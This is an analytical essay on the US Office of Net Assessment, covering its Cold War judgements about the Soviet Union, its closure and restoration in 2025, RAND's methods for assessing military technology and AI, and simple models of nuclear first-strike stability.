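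Ermarth also feared that technicians had come to dominate a subject that was really about people. He repeated a story that Nelson sent only two signals at Trafalgar, because his captains already knew how he meant to fight. He thought Soviet doctrine had always put the commander and his staff at the centre. An analyst who compared only radios and satellites would miss this difference.

### How Moscow saw the balance

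An American analysis from the later 1980s, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, illustrates Marshall's warning that Soviet analysts probably used different scenarios from American ones. According to the analysis, Soviet war planners expected to win a conventional war in Europe and worried most that it would suddenly escalate to general nuclear war. Removing fast ballistic missiles would have eased that worry considerably. American analysts who calculated only the results of a surprise attack in peacetime were therefore not studying the scenario that most worried Soviet planners.

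Marshall later sponsored a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes two mistakes that the study identified. American officials had come to play down the probability of a pre-emptive Soviet strike, so they might have provoked one in a crisis. They had also overlooked how far the Soviet defence industry drove the arms build-up, and so exaggerated Moscow's aggressive intentions.

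These mistakes are compatible, because a government can have little wish for war and still plan to strike first once it believes war is coming. An analyst who infers intentions from the number of missiles may therefore overestimate the danger in peacetime and underestimate it in a crisis. The interviews are not conclusive, because former officials had reasons to make their old government look less aggressive. Marshall was not entirely persuaded by their account of the defence industry, even though it fitted his earlier work on Soviet organisations.

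### Bombers and Soviet air defences

The office's advice on the B-1 bomber is a well-known example of turning an asymmetry into a strategy. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, partly because American missiles on land and at sea seemed to make a new bomber unnecessary. Krepinevich reports that the office suggested senior officials consider the bomber's effect on Soviet spending. The Soviet Union had a border of more than 37,000 miles, an intense fear of air attack and a separate military service for air defence, and it often spent more on air defence than on its nuclear forces. A new American bomber would encourage Moscow to keep spending this way, which would cost the Soviets far more than the bombers would cost the United States.

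The Reagan administration revived the B-1 in 1981, partly because of this argument. According to Krepinevich, American analysts later calculated that the Soviet Union had spent about ten times as much on air defence as the United States had spent on bombers. It still never became able to defeat an American air attack, and the analysts called the Soviet programme a "hideously expensive failure".

There is good evidence that Moscow was inclined to spend heavily on air defence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) traces this idea to Marshall and Joseph Loftus, who concluded at RAND that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders with this inclination. Soviet air defence also had its own powerful service to argue for money. In 1955 the CIA's *Air Defense of the Sino-Soviet Bloc, 1955-1960* estimated that the bloc had about 900,000 people in air defence and an authorised strength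 of some 14,600 fighter aircraft. By 1961 the Soviet Union was deploying anti-aircraft missiles on a large scale and installing partly automated control systems. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* took the scale of this effort as a sign that air defence had high priority.

All of this happened long before the B-1, and more than a decade before Marshall's office existed. American bombers in general may still have been an important cause, since the United States already had a large bomber force in the 1950s. But the early figures make it hard to credit the B-1 or the office's advice with much of the total.

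The tenfold figure also compares all Soviet spending on air defence with all American spending on bombers, but the argument depends on how much of the Soviet spending the bombers caused. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion on bombers and the Soviet Union spent $100 billion on air defence. If the Soviet Union would have spent $60 billion anyway, the bombers caused $40 billion of the spending, four times their own cost. If it would have spent $95 billion anyway, they caused only $5 billion, half their cost. At a ratio of ten to one, the bombers cost the Soviet Union more than the United States only if they caused more than a tenth of Soviet air defence spending.

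American bombers as a whole probably passed that test, because the Soviet Union would have had much less need for a nationwide air defence without them. The claim is weaker for the B-1, because Krepinevich gives no figure for the Soviet spending it added, and Moscow also had to defend against the older B-52s. Soviet planning documents that linked new air defences to the B-1 would be much better evidence. A change in Soviet spending after the United States cancelled the B-1 in 1977 or revived it in 1981 would also help, although the B-52s would make the B-1's effect harder to isolate.

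The effect on American security also depends on what Moscow would otherwise have done with the money. Encouraging it to buy air defences made the United States safer if it would have bought more counterforce missiles instead. If it would simply have spent less on its armed forces, the bombers made the military competition more expensive without removing any missiles. Bombers did have one advantage for crisis stability, since they take hours to arrive and so add less than fast missiles do to the fear of a sudden attack.

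### The burden of Soviet defence

In the early 1970s, American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and that both countries spent about 6 per cent of national output on defence. Yet the Soviet Union had a much larger military. Krepinevich says that Marshall's office rejected the idea that Soviet leaders were "miracle makers" and concluded that the Soviet Union was spending a much larger share of its output on defence.

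If American output is 100, Soviet output in the original estimate is 50. Soviet military spending, at 6 per cent of output, would have been 3, half the American figure of 6. The CIA later raised its estimate of the Soviet share to between 16 and 18 per cent. With Soviet output again taken as 50, that gives spending of 8 to 9, a third to a half more than the United States, which is much easier to reconcile with a larger Soviet military. If the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed, the same spending would have been an even heavier burden. Spending of 8, for example, would take 20 per cent of an economy of 40, rather than 16 per cent of an economy of 50.

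This is the strongest of the claimed successes. The office disagreed with the accepted figure, and Krepinevich reports that economic data released after the Cold War showed a higher burden than even the CIA's revised estimate. He also credits the office for the CIA's revision, but does not discuss what else the agency had learned in the meantime.

The estimate supported Marshall's conclusion that time was on the American side, so Washington did not have to negotiate from weakness. It could not show when the Soviet Union would reach its limit or whether its leaders would respond by cutting forces. This uncertainty matters for deterrence because a government that expects to fall behind may prefer a confrontation while it is still strong.

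### China and long wars

Krepinevich writes that four years before the Soviet Union collapsed, the office concluded that it was in fundamental decline and that the United States should start thinking about China. During the 1990s, the office decided that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, while many people in Washington expected trade and diplomacy to make China cooperative. The office's planning exercises showed that the US military had no concept for defending its Asian allies against Chinese aggression.

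China's military power did grow greatly, so the office was right to pay attention early. Its judgement about Chinese intentions is harder to assess. Chinese leaders may already have had those intentions in the 1990s, or may have formed them later as their country grew richer and relations with Washington worsened. The military build-up fits either account. To test the prediction properly, historians would need to know what the office expected China to do, by when, and with how much confidence.

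Being right early also gave the office little influence. The Air Force and Navy did not set up a joint office to work on the problem, under the name Air-Sea Battle, until 2010, and Krepinevich says rivalry between the services then obstructed it. By his account, a later concept for defending the chain of islands from Japan to Indonesia had more effect and shaped Japanese defence planning.

A 2016 study of long wars against a major power is a better test, because its findings were specific. It recommended large stocks of munitions, warned that American industry could not quickly increase production of important weapons, and identified shortages of skilled labour and of materials such as rare-earth metals. Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, had been surprised that anyone wanted to study the subject. Krepinevich argues that the United States would have been much better prepared for Russia's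 full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 if officials had acted on the study. It was possible to foresee that a long war would use up ammunition faster than factories could replace it without predicting that invasion. The office's best-known work on technology, a 1992 assessment of what it called a military-technical revolution, was more speculative.

### Criticisms and replies

Secrecy makes it difficult to tell how typical these successes are. If an office made 200 judgements about the future over fifty years and only 30 turned out well, its supporters could still write a persuasive article about the best ten. Krepinevich says his examples are only a glimpse of the office's work because the rest is so highly classified, but this means readers cannot see the failures either.

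Published research does not fill the gap. *Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit* (Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal, 2026) systematically reviewed the literature and found it fragmented and dominated by practical guides, case studies of institutions and American policy debates, with few descriptions of the products of net assessment. Internal criticism, such as Marshall's 1974 review of a naval assessment, can improve an assessment before officials read it, but it does not record how the judgements turned out.

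Defenders reply that the people who could read the classified work valued it. In 1997 William Cohen, the new defence secretary, considered moving the office out of the Pentagon to the National War College. In 2013 a later secretary, Chuck Hagel, looked into closing it, and six former defence secretaries from both parties urged him to keep it, writing that it had "repeatedly paid enormous dividends". Their letter is good evidence that the office was useful to them but weaker evidence that its forecasts were accurate, because a study can help an official think about a problem even when its predictions fail.

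Marshall's prestige may have made criticism of the office less likely. The Nation's *The Man From ONA*, a profile written when he was 78, observed that many of his former staff had moved to industry, universities and military think tanks, and that the press treated him with reverence. People who owed their careers or research contracts to the office would have found it hard to judge it independently.

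Another criticism is threat inflation, or making a rival look more dangerous than it is. The interviews that Marshall sponsored support this charge against American analysis of Soviet intentions in general, but the office's own record is mixed. Its reports on command systems drew attention to Soviet weaknesses. Its work on the defence burden suggested that Moscow could not keep up the competition indefinitely, although it also implied that Soviet leaders were making a greater military effort than Washington had thought.

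Republican critics concentrated on money and politics. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2025, asking about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade. He believed the office was failing in its mission and wasting money. Fox News (2025) reported the complaint that it had paid for projects unrelated to its purpose. The Federalist, a partisan conservative outlet, accused the office in *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025) of giving contracts to a central figure in what it called the "Russia collusion hoax", meaning the allegations that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had worked with Russia.

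The Independent reported that Grassley put the saving from closing the office at more than $20 million a year. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), in a report from The New York Times, gave the office's annual cost as $10 million to $20 million, in a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion. Even $20 million is about 0.002 per cent of that budget, so the closure matters little as a way of saving money. Grassley's questions about what the contracts bought remain open, because an office can produce good assessments and still manage its contracts badly.

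Defenders of the office saw a political motive for its closure. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed to a Pentagon social media post from the day after the closure that repeated the accusation about Russia. The Hill's *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion article, called the decision "vendetta-driven". Krepinevich cited a source familiar with the office's activities to argue that it was already working on seven of Hegseth's seventeen priorities, and warned that its independence would be hard to recover once lost. RSIS also credited the office with contributing to victory in the Cold War. That claim is much harder to support than the finding about the Soviet defence burden, because so many other things contributed to the victory.

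### Closure, restoration and similar offices abroad

Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), his memo moved the office's civilian staff to other jobs in the department, sent military staff back to their services and cancelled the office's contracts. It also gave the deputy defence secretary thirty days to produce a plan to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said the department remained committed to "rigorous, forward-looking strategic assessments".

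Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget. In July 2026, Schäfer and colleagues described it as a reduced, lower-ranking organisation more closely tied to the rest of the Pentagon. Its head no longer reports directly to the defence secretary. Losing that direct line could matter more than the smaller budget, since Marshall had relied on it to deliver findings that other officials disliked.

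Other countries have taken up the idea. Britain's defence secretary announced a net assessment unit in December 2020, and it reports directly to the secretary. Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended net assessment as a basis for planning. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, proposed an independent branch of at most ten permanent staff, arguing that American assessments reflect American interests and that rivals would respond differently to Australia than to the United States. Germany has no comparable unit, and Schäfer and colleagues want it to create one. They also describe a small net assessment cell at NATO headquarters and long-established Russian and Chinese equivalents that work more closely with military planners and are less independent than the Western offices.

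## Net assessment of technology competitions

Most of the Pentagon's Cold War assessments compared weapons that both sides already had. Technologies are harder to compare, because a lead in research becomes a military advantage only after several more steps. Engineers have to turn the technology into a weapon or other useful system. Armed forces then have to buy enough of it, train people to use it and change their plans to suit it. Meanwhile, the rival looks for countermeasures.

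Suppose a country builds a sensor that can find 90 per cent of an enemy's mobile missile launchers. The enemy has 50 launchers, so the sensor finds 45. The country has 60 long-range missiles, each of which destroys its target, so it can destroy all 45. The enemy then builds 150 decoys that look like launchers to the sensor. The sensor now finds 180 objects, only 45 of them real, so 60 missiles would destroy about 15 launchers on average. If only half of the missile crews can receive the sensor's data in time, the figure drops to seven or eight, even though the sensor still finds 90 per cent of the launchers.

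*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a "theory of victory", meaning an account of how better AI would lead to a result worth having. A lead may also be short. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals can copy abilities from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without breaking into the systems themselves.

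### The military-technical revolution

In the mid-1970s, Soviet military theorists began to discuss a coming revolution in warfare. They expected it to come from precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a later study by the American think tank CSBA. The United States was building much of this technology, but Soviet officers were thinking more about its consequences. In 1991 Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviets were right.

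In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a preliminary assessment finished in July 1992 and published ten years later, Krepinevich (2002) argued that a military-technical revolution requires four things: new technology, military systems that use it, new ideas about how to fight, and organisations able to carry out those ideas. He thought armed forces had often noticed a new technology and still failed to benefit from it because they kept their old ideas and organisations.

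The fall of France in 1940 was one of his main examples. France and Germany both had aircraft, tanks and radios. The Germans combined them in fast armoured attacks, while the French planned to use theirs to improve on the methods of the First World War. Britain had been a leader in tank warfare, and British writers described the new kind of attack before the Germans carried it out, but the British army did not reorganise to fight that way. The Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British carriers, which slowed Britain's development of carrier warfare. Germany dominated on land until 1942, but neither the American nor the Japanese navy gained similar dominance at sea, because both recognised what carriers could do.

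These cases show that countries with similar hardware can get very different results, but not that organisation generally matters more than hardware, because in 1940 the hardware was roughly equal. Krepinevich recognised that nuclear weapons were different, because their value was so obvious that states with the need and the ability quickly began competing for them. Organisation is also easy to credit after a victory. Germany had unusual reasons to innovate, since the Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and aircraft. Its officers had few old weapons to defend, and they knew that Germany would probably lose a long war.

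Krepinevich predicted that war would increasingly become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because anything sensors could identify and track would be in great danger. He expected tanks, crewed aircraft, large warships and large satellites to become less central, and small, stealthy, networked systems to become more important. Hiders would respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and constant movement. American forces had already had trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

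He also thought some states would see nuclear weapons as a countermeasure to advanced conventional forces. If so, a lead in conventional technology could give weaker rivals a reason to acquire nuclear weapons or rely on them more. The Russian theorists whose work he summarised thought that fast, long-range conventional strikes would make it so hard to recover from the first blow that a defender might have to strike first. Schelling described the same pressure, though here it starts with non-nuclear weapons.

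Krepinevich considered an advantage based on a single technology "likely to be ephemeral". A rival can buy or copy one weapon, but the ability to connect many sensors, networks and weapons is harder to copy because it depends on training and organisation.

### What happened after 1992

Marshall wrote in 2002 that the assessment had held up well, but he had commissioned it. Later wars give a more mixed picture.

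The prediction about countermeasures has been the most accurate. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there were remotely piloted and useless without a communications link, so both sides had turned to jamming. Krepinevich had also warned that a weaker state might use insurgency and terrorism to make a war long and bloody. In 2003, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought insurgents for years.

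His timing was less accurate. He thought the change might take another ten or twenty years, and that a key breakthrough would come when armed forces connected the networks that find targets to the networks of weapons that attack them. American forces made progress in the following decades, but large organisations have been slow to adopt such systems. NATO announced only in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters follow events and make decisions, was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). NATO had tested it extensively in exercises, but these cannot show how well it would work if a major power were attacking its satellites and communications.

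The war in Ukraine fits badly with another of his expectations, that precise strikes across a whole country might cripple an enemy before its army was defeated. Russia has fired missiles across Ukraine since 2022, but the two armies still spent years fighting over small amounts of ground. A defender of the theory could reply that Russia had the missiles but lacked the organisation to use them properly. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every disappointing result is blamed on poor organisation.

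Krepinevich's list of possible competitors shows how little a country's technology and wealth reveal about its intentions. He thought Germany and Japan had the resources to compete immediately if they chose. He put China in a second group that might start competing seriously in about ten years. Germany and Japan did not try, and China became the United States' main rival.

Organisation is still an obstacle to military AI adoption in the United States. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces must overcome to adopt AI quickly. An assessor who looked only at the quality of American AI models would miss all of them.

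### RAND's net technical assessment

Krepinevich's study was broad and speculative. In 2021 the Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted a more regular process that it could apply to many technologies in time to inform its budget. The result was net technical assessment, RAND's adaptation of net assessment to a single technology area. Schmid and colleagues ran the process 17 times in 18 months, with technical help from five other research organisations. They covered 14 areas that the Pentagon considered critical, holding more than one workshop on broad areas such as space and AI.

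Marshall's approach started with a competition and then looked for the technologies that might matter in it. Schmid and colleagues chose a technology first, because they feared that forecasting progress in every field at once would introduce too much error. They kept Marshall's six principles, including the idea that military power depends on the scenario.

The first step was to divide each area into smaller technologies, because an area like "quantum science", which includes computers, sensors and communications, is too broad for anyone to rate its military value sensibly. A team of experts chose three to twelve technologies that seemed achievable within twenty years and likely to have a high military impact. In case the experts had missed something important, a senior Pentagon official reviewed the list when possible, and workshop participants could suggest additions. The experts then described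 how mature each technology was, how fast it was improving and what might hold it back.

Next, the team compared countries using four measures based on scientific papers and patents:

- High-impact publications are papers among the most-cited 10 per cent for their year.
- Quality-adjusted patents give more weight to inventions that belong to large patent families, which are groups of related patents, often filed in several countries.
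- Organisational capacity is the number of organisations publishing papers or holding patents in the field.
- Network density is the share of possible pairs of organisations that have actually written papers together.

For example, five organisations can form ten pairs. If four of those pairs have written papers together, the density is 0.4. Real densities are much lower because the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of organisations. A thousand organisations can form almost half a million pairs.

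Experts chose the database search terms to try to exclude irrelevant results, since a search for "quantum" would find many papers unrelated to quantum communications. But strict terms can miss relevant work that uses different words. The databases also leave out secret research, which may be the most important kind for weapons. The four measures cover invention better than production, so a country could do well on all of them and still be unable to manufacture a reliable system.

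### Scenarios and votes

The team presented its findings at a day-long workshop for technical experts, military officers, strategists and regional specialists. Participants considered three scenarios: peacetime competition between great powers, hostile activity against an American partner that stopped short of open war, and major combat. Schmid and colleagues chose the scenarios mainly for their importance to American strategy and made only small adjustments to suit the technology, which made it harder for enthusiasts to invent a war in which their preferred technology would be decisive.

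For each scenario, participants proposed "technology opportunities", or specific uses of a technology to achieve a military aim. They had to describe the system, how forces would use it and which problem it would solve. An opportunity could also help indirectly, for example by making training better or cheaper. Participants then gave each opportunity two scores from 0 to 5.

| Score | Military advantage | Time needed to develop and field it |
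|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never, because it is physically impossible |
| 1 | Relevant, but with no direct effect | Unlikely within 20 years |
| 2 | Makes a mission somewhat more convenient | 10 to 20 years |
| 3 | Gives some advantage in a mission | 5 to 10 years |
| 4 | Gives a critical advantage | Within current Pentagon plans, or prototypes exist |
| 5 | Fundamentally changes how American forces operate | 1 to 2 years |

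An average score can hide a serious disagreement. If ten people all give an opportunity a 3 for military advantage, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if five people think it is nearly useless and give it a 1, while the other five think it is revolutionary and give it a 5. The team looked for opportunities with widely spread scores, asked participants to explain their votes and assumptions, and then had everyone vote again. If participants still disagreed, the team recorded the disagreement.

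Schmid and colleagues took this idea from the Delphi method, which combines expert judgements over several rounds. The classic version keeps answers anonymous so that senior or confident people do not sway the others. RAND's participants explained their answers in the same room, so a second vote might converge because someone had presented good evidence or because someone important had swayed the others. An outsider would need the participants' reasons as well as their scores to tell which had happened.

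Another problem for studying nuclear deterrence is that the scale measures only advantage. A sensor that could find a rival's nuclear launchers might be rated 5 even if it made the rival more likely to fire early in a crisis.

Participants ended the day by considering which technologies would help an adversary more than the United States. Several weeks later, intelligence officials reviewed the draft findings in a two-hour video conference. They had received the reports in advance, with a three-page list of questions, and could correct mistakes about foreign progress or point out countermeasures that rivals had or planned to buy. Schmid and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating RAND's mistake over Soviet bomber engines in the 1950s. The review is a sensible safeguard, but two hours is short for a subject that Marshall and Loftus researched for years. The review also came after the votes, so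 participants may have scored a technology without knowing about a secret countermeasure that would defeat it.

### China's lead in quantum keys

The quantum assessment shows how the parts of the process fit together. One technology it covered was quantum key distribution, a way of sharing the secret keys that encrypt messages. The sender encodes a key in quantum states, such as those of single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures those states disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect the intrusion and discard the key.

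China was well ahead in this field. One of the team's slides counted the organisations active between 2016 and 2020, and a separate analysis covered quantum communications from 2016 to 2022.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research organisations publishing papers, 2016–2020 | 1,092 | 523 |
| Organisations with patents, 2016–2020 | 201 | 59 |
| Network density, 2016–2022 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
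| Partners of the best-connected organisation, 2016–2022 | 530 | 371 |

The best-connected organisations were the University of Science and Technology in China and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the United States. China had also built working systems, including a network that linked satellites to the ground and sent keys through optical fibre. Chinese researchers reported in 2021 that it covered 4,600 kilometres.

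Workshop participants then considered military uses of the technology, which in the three scenarios was mainly used to protect messages between friendly ships, aircraft or other platforms. They thought it would bring little advantage because it protects messages from interception but not from interference, which was a major problem in many important missions. Forces could also give both platforms the same secret key by other means, which had technical advantages over quantum methods. The assessment concluded that China was the clear leader but that the technology had limited military use in the near or medium term.

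This conclusion is more useful than a ranking of countries by patents, which would have made China's lead look like a reason for alarm. But the conclusion depends on the chosen scenarios. A scenario about permanent cables between command posts might have produced a higher score, since radio jamming would matter less, but perhaps not by much, because conventional shared keys would still have been an alternative.

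Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that such findings go out of date and recommend regular updates. Updates are especially important for AI because the workshops on it took place in 2021 and 2022, before developers had built most of the AI systems that armed forces are now trying to adopt.

### The cost of studying one area at a time

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the method. Because each assessment covers one area, it cannot compare technologies from different areas that could do the same job, or identify complementarities, where two technologies are worth more together than their separate values would suggest.

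Both problems came up in the workshops. Some participants in the workshop on hypersonic weapons wanted to discuss slower missiles, which could carry out many of the same missions. Others wanted to include AI in workshops on different subjects because it can improve many military systems, even though AI had its own workshop.

Assessors who overlook how two technologies complement each other can mistake a dangerous combination for a harmless one. Suppose a missile launcher moves once an hour. The enemy's satellites photograph the area every six hours, and its analysts need another six hours to search the pictures. More satellites could provide pictures every 20 minutes, but the analysts would still take six hours to search them. AI could search the pictures in five minutes, but with the old satellites the next picture might be six hours away. Participants in separate workshops could reasonably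 give each technology a low score. With both, the enemy could find the launcher within 25 minutes of its arrival and have at least 35 minutes to attack it before it moved again.

Schmid and colleagues considered assessing several areas together but decided that participants needed a shared understanding of the technology, which would be impossible with all 14 areas at once. They had good reason, since 14 areas can form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and each area contains several technologies. But an assessor does not have to study every combination, because a scenario can narrow the choice. For example, an assessor who wants to know whether launchers can hide has a reason to put satellites and AI in the same workshop, but little reason to include renewable energy.

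Ford and Meyerriecks (2022) went further in some respects. In *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy*, they proposed that the United States government make comparative assessments of technology regularly. They wrote for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government and supplied experts for RAND's project. The assessments would cover trends, important competitions, risks and opportunities, and would serve many users inside and outside the federal government. They thought officials were not getting enough of this analysis, and recommended a pilot programme that would draw on government-funded research centres, universities and companies. The programme would give assessors better information about technology, but that information would not by itself show how several technologies would work together in a war.

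NNCTA, a network of American academics funded by the National Science Foundation, examined links between areas of technology in a one-year pilot. The network noted that progress in AI depends on better computer chips, while AI could speed up the discovery and manufacture of new chips. A country's lead in one field may therefore depend on its position in another. The pilot dealt mainly with the economy and national competitiveness, so it did not test how AI and other technologies would combine on a battlefield.

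### Contests instead of technologies

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) organises the problem differently. It examines how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Studying a contest includes countermeasures from the start. An analyst who studies hiding against finding, for example, has to consider sensors, AI and decoys together, even though they belong to different technology areas.

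The analysis of quantity and quality challenges the American habit of buying small numbers of very capable weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes RAND's example in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

The result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It assumes that everyone can shoot at once and that each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting. A side's strength is then its lethality per aircraft multiplied by the square of its number of aircraft. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. A side with three times as many aircraft can therefore match a ninefold advantage in lethality.

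RAND took the figure of nine from the end of the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. It suggested this was about as large an advantage as any side could expect over a sophisticated opponent. One historical case is weak evidence for an upper limit, and the result is sensitive to the limit chosen. Under the same equations, the result also depends on whether all the drones can fight at once.

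| Assumption | Fighters left | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters are 9 times as lethal; all 950 drones fight at once | 0 | 304 |
| Fighters are 12 times as lethal; all 950 drones fight at once | 122 | 0 |
| Fighters are 9 times as lethal; drones arrive in two waves of 475 | 200 | 0 |

Drones might arrive in waves because there are too few airfields, their commanders lose contact with them, or the enemy attacks some before they take off. A larger force is therefore valuable only if its owner can get it to the fight all at once. This supports Krepinevich's argument about organisation.

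The argument about cost is stronger. RAND estimated that China's crewed J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more to overcome better weapons, but here the 950 drones could cost less than 300 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal as a drone to break even. Robotic aircraft need no life support, ejection seats or pilot training, and armed forces could store them for years, as they do missiles. The drones' cost advantage would shrink if the superior fighters also flew without pilots, because they would then save some of the same costs.

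RAND's findings on hiding and finding forces favour the finder less than Krepinevich's did. The analysts imagined "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move forces when no satellite was overhead. Commanders have often improvised deception, and AI could help them plan it continuously. The analysts also pointed out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly.

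Computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, so that mathematical point does not settle the matter. A finder with enough missiles to attack every likely target may not need a perfect picture of the battlefield. The stronger argument is that no AI, however capable, can analyse information its sensors never collected. Hiders can exploit this by staying out of sight, and they can use decoys to make the information that finders do collect less reliable.

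RAND expected AI to change military command less than many people assume. It expected mission command, in which senior commanders set the aims and local commanders decide how to achieve them, to survive because headquarters and front-line units would still know different things and communications would not always let them share everything. This would remain true even with a brilliant central AI, which might seem to favour giving all decisions to headquarters, or autonomous drones, which might seem to favour giving them to units at the front.

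In the cyber contest, attackers currently have an advantage because they may need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. RAND thought AI could help defenders most by preventing flaws as programmers write the software. But defensive AI can also become a target. An attacker who takes control of a system that monitors a whole network may gain access to everything it was meant to protect.

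Based on these findings, Burdette and his co-authors recommended that American forces use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They called their assessment preliminary. It considers AI across four contests, but not the combined effect of AI and every other new technology. The contests also affect each other. For example, a large drone force may lose its advantage if an enemy breaks into its control network, and some drones may be more useful as decoys than as weapons.

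An assessor could still combine RAND's two approaches, first using the measures from Schmid and colleagues to estimate how quickly each country's sensors and decoys are likely to improve, then studying the contest between them to judge whether the improvement would matter.

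## How to measure deterrence stability

A contest between sensors and decoys matters to nuclear deterrence only if it changes whether a government could retaliate, or whether leaders think it could. Counting weapons doesn't establish either. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study of American and Soviet forces, found that the types of weapons and how each side deployed them affected stability more than total numbers did. Cutting both arsenals without improving how they were based might even make a first strike more likely.

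An assessor has to estimate how many weapons would survive a first strike and reach their targets, how long leaders would have to decide, how vulnerable each government believes it is, and how much pressure it feels to build more weapons. Analysts can calculate surviving weapons with a simple formula and work out decision time from missile flight times. Beliefs and pressure are harder to estimate, but an assessment still has to include them. Even RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a guide to calculating these measures, defines stability by what each superpower perceives about the other's motives.

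### The retaliation chain

Wohlstetter's hurdles for a retaliating force can be written as a chain of multiplications:

weapons that arrive = weapons × (1 − chance found × chance destroyed if found) × chance orders arrive × chance of penetrating defences

Suppose a hypothetical state has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one warhead. An enemy that strikes first has a 0.3 chance of finding each launcher and a 0.8 chance of destroying any launcher it finds. Orders reach 95 per cent of the surviving crews, and 90 per cent of the warheads they fire get through the enemy's defences.

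| Stage | Calculation | Warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | | 100 |
| Survive | 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) | 76 |
| Receive orders | 76 × 0.95 | 72 |
| Arrive | 72.2 × 0.9 | 65 |

If this state fired first, it would lose no launchers and about 86 warheads would arrive. Its enemy would therefore suffer 65 nuclear explosions if it attacked first, instead of 86. This gap is a rough measure of crisis stability, because a wider gap gives each side more reason to strike first. The formula can also give a rough measure of the pressure to build more launchers. If better sensors doubled the chance of finding each launcher to 0.6, the state would need 146 launchers to get 65 warheads through.

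Real inputs, including the number of weapons, are hard to find. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. It also lists 320 launchers for the silo-based DF-31B missile, but only about 150 warheads for them. An attacker that could not tell loaded silos from empty ones would have to attack all 320.

There is little wartime evidence on finding and destroying launchers. Iraq launched 88 Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Atlantic Council, coalition forces observed 42 of the launches, but their aircraft got close enough to release weapons in only eight cases, and nobody confirmed destroying a single launcher. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. The invented state's loss of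 24 per cent of its launchers falls between these cases. But Israel had prepared for years and had smuggled drones into Iran. Even so, Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, and an attacker trying to escape nuclear retaliation would have to do far better than Israel did.

A warhead's chance of penetrating defences also depends on how many warheads survive a first strike. A defence that could stop 20 warheads would stop about a fifth of a salvo of 95, but four-fifths of a salvo of 25. Missile defence is therefore most useful to a state that has already struck first. This helps explain why Kent and Thaler's *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability between the superpowers.

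### Published models of survival

The best-known recent calculations are in Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* gives the assumptions behind one of their estimates of how well accurate missiles can destroy silos. The attacker fires two 335-kiloton warheads from Minuteman III missiles at a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. The missiles' median miss distance fell from 183 metres in 1985 to about 120 metres. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article, gives a separate estimate for submarine-launched missiles.

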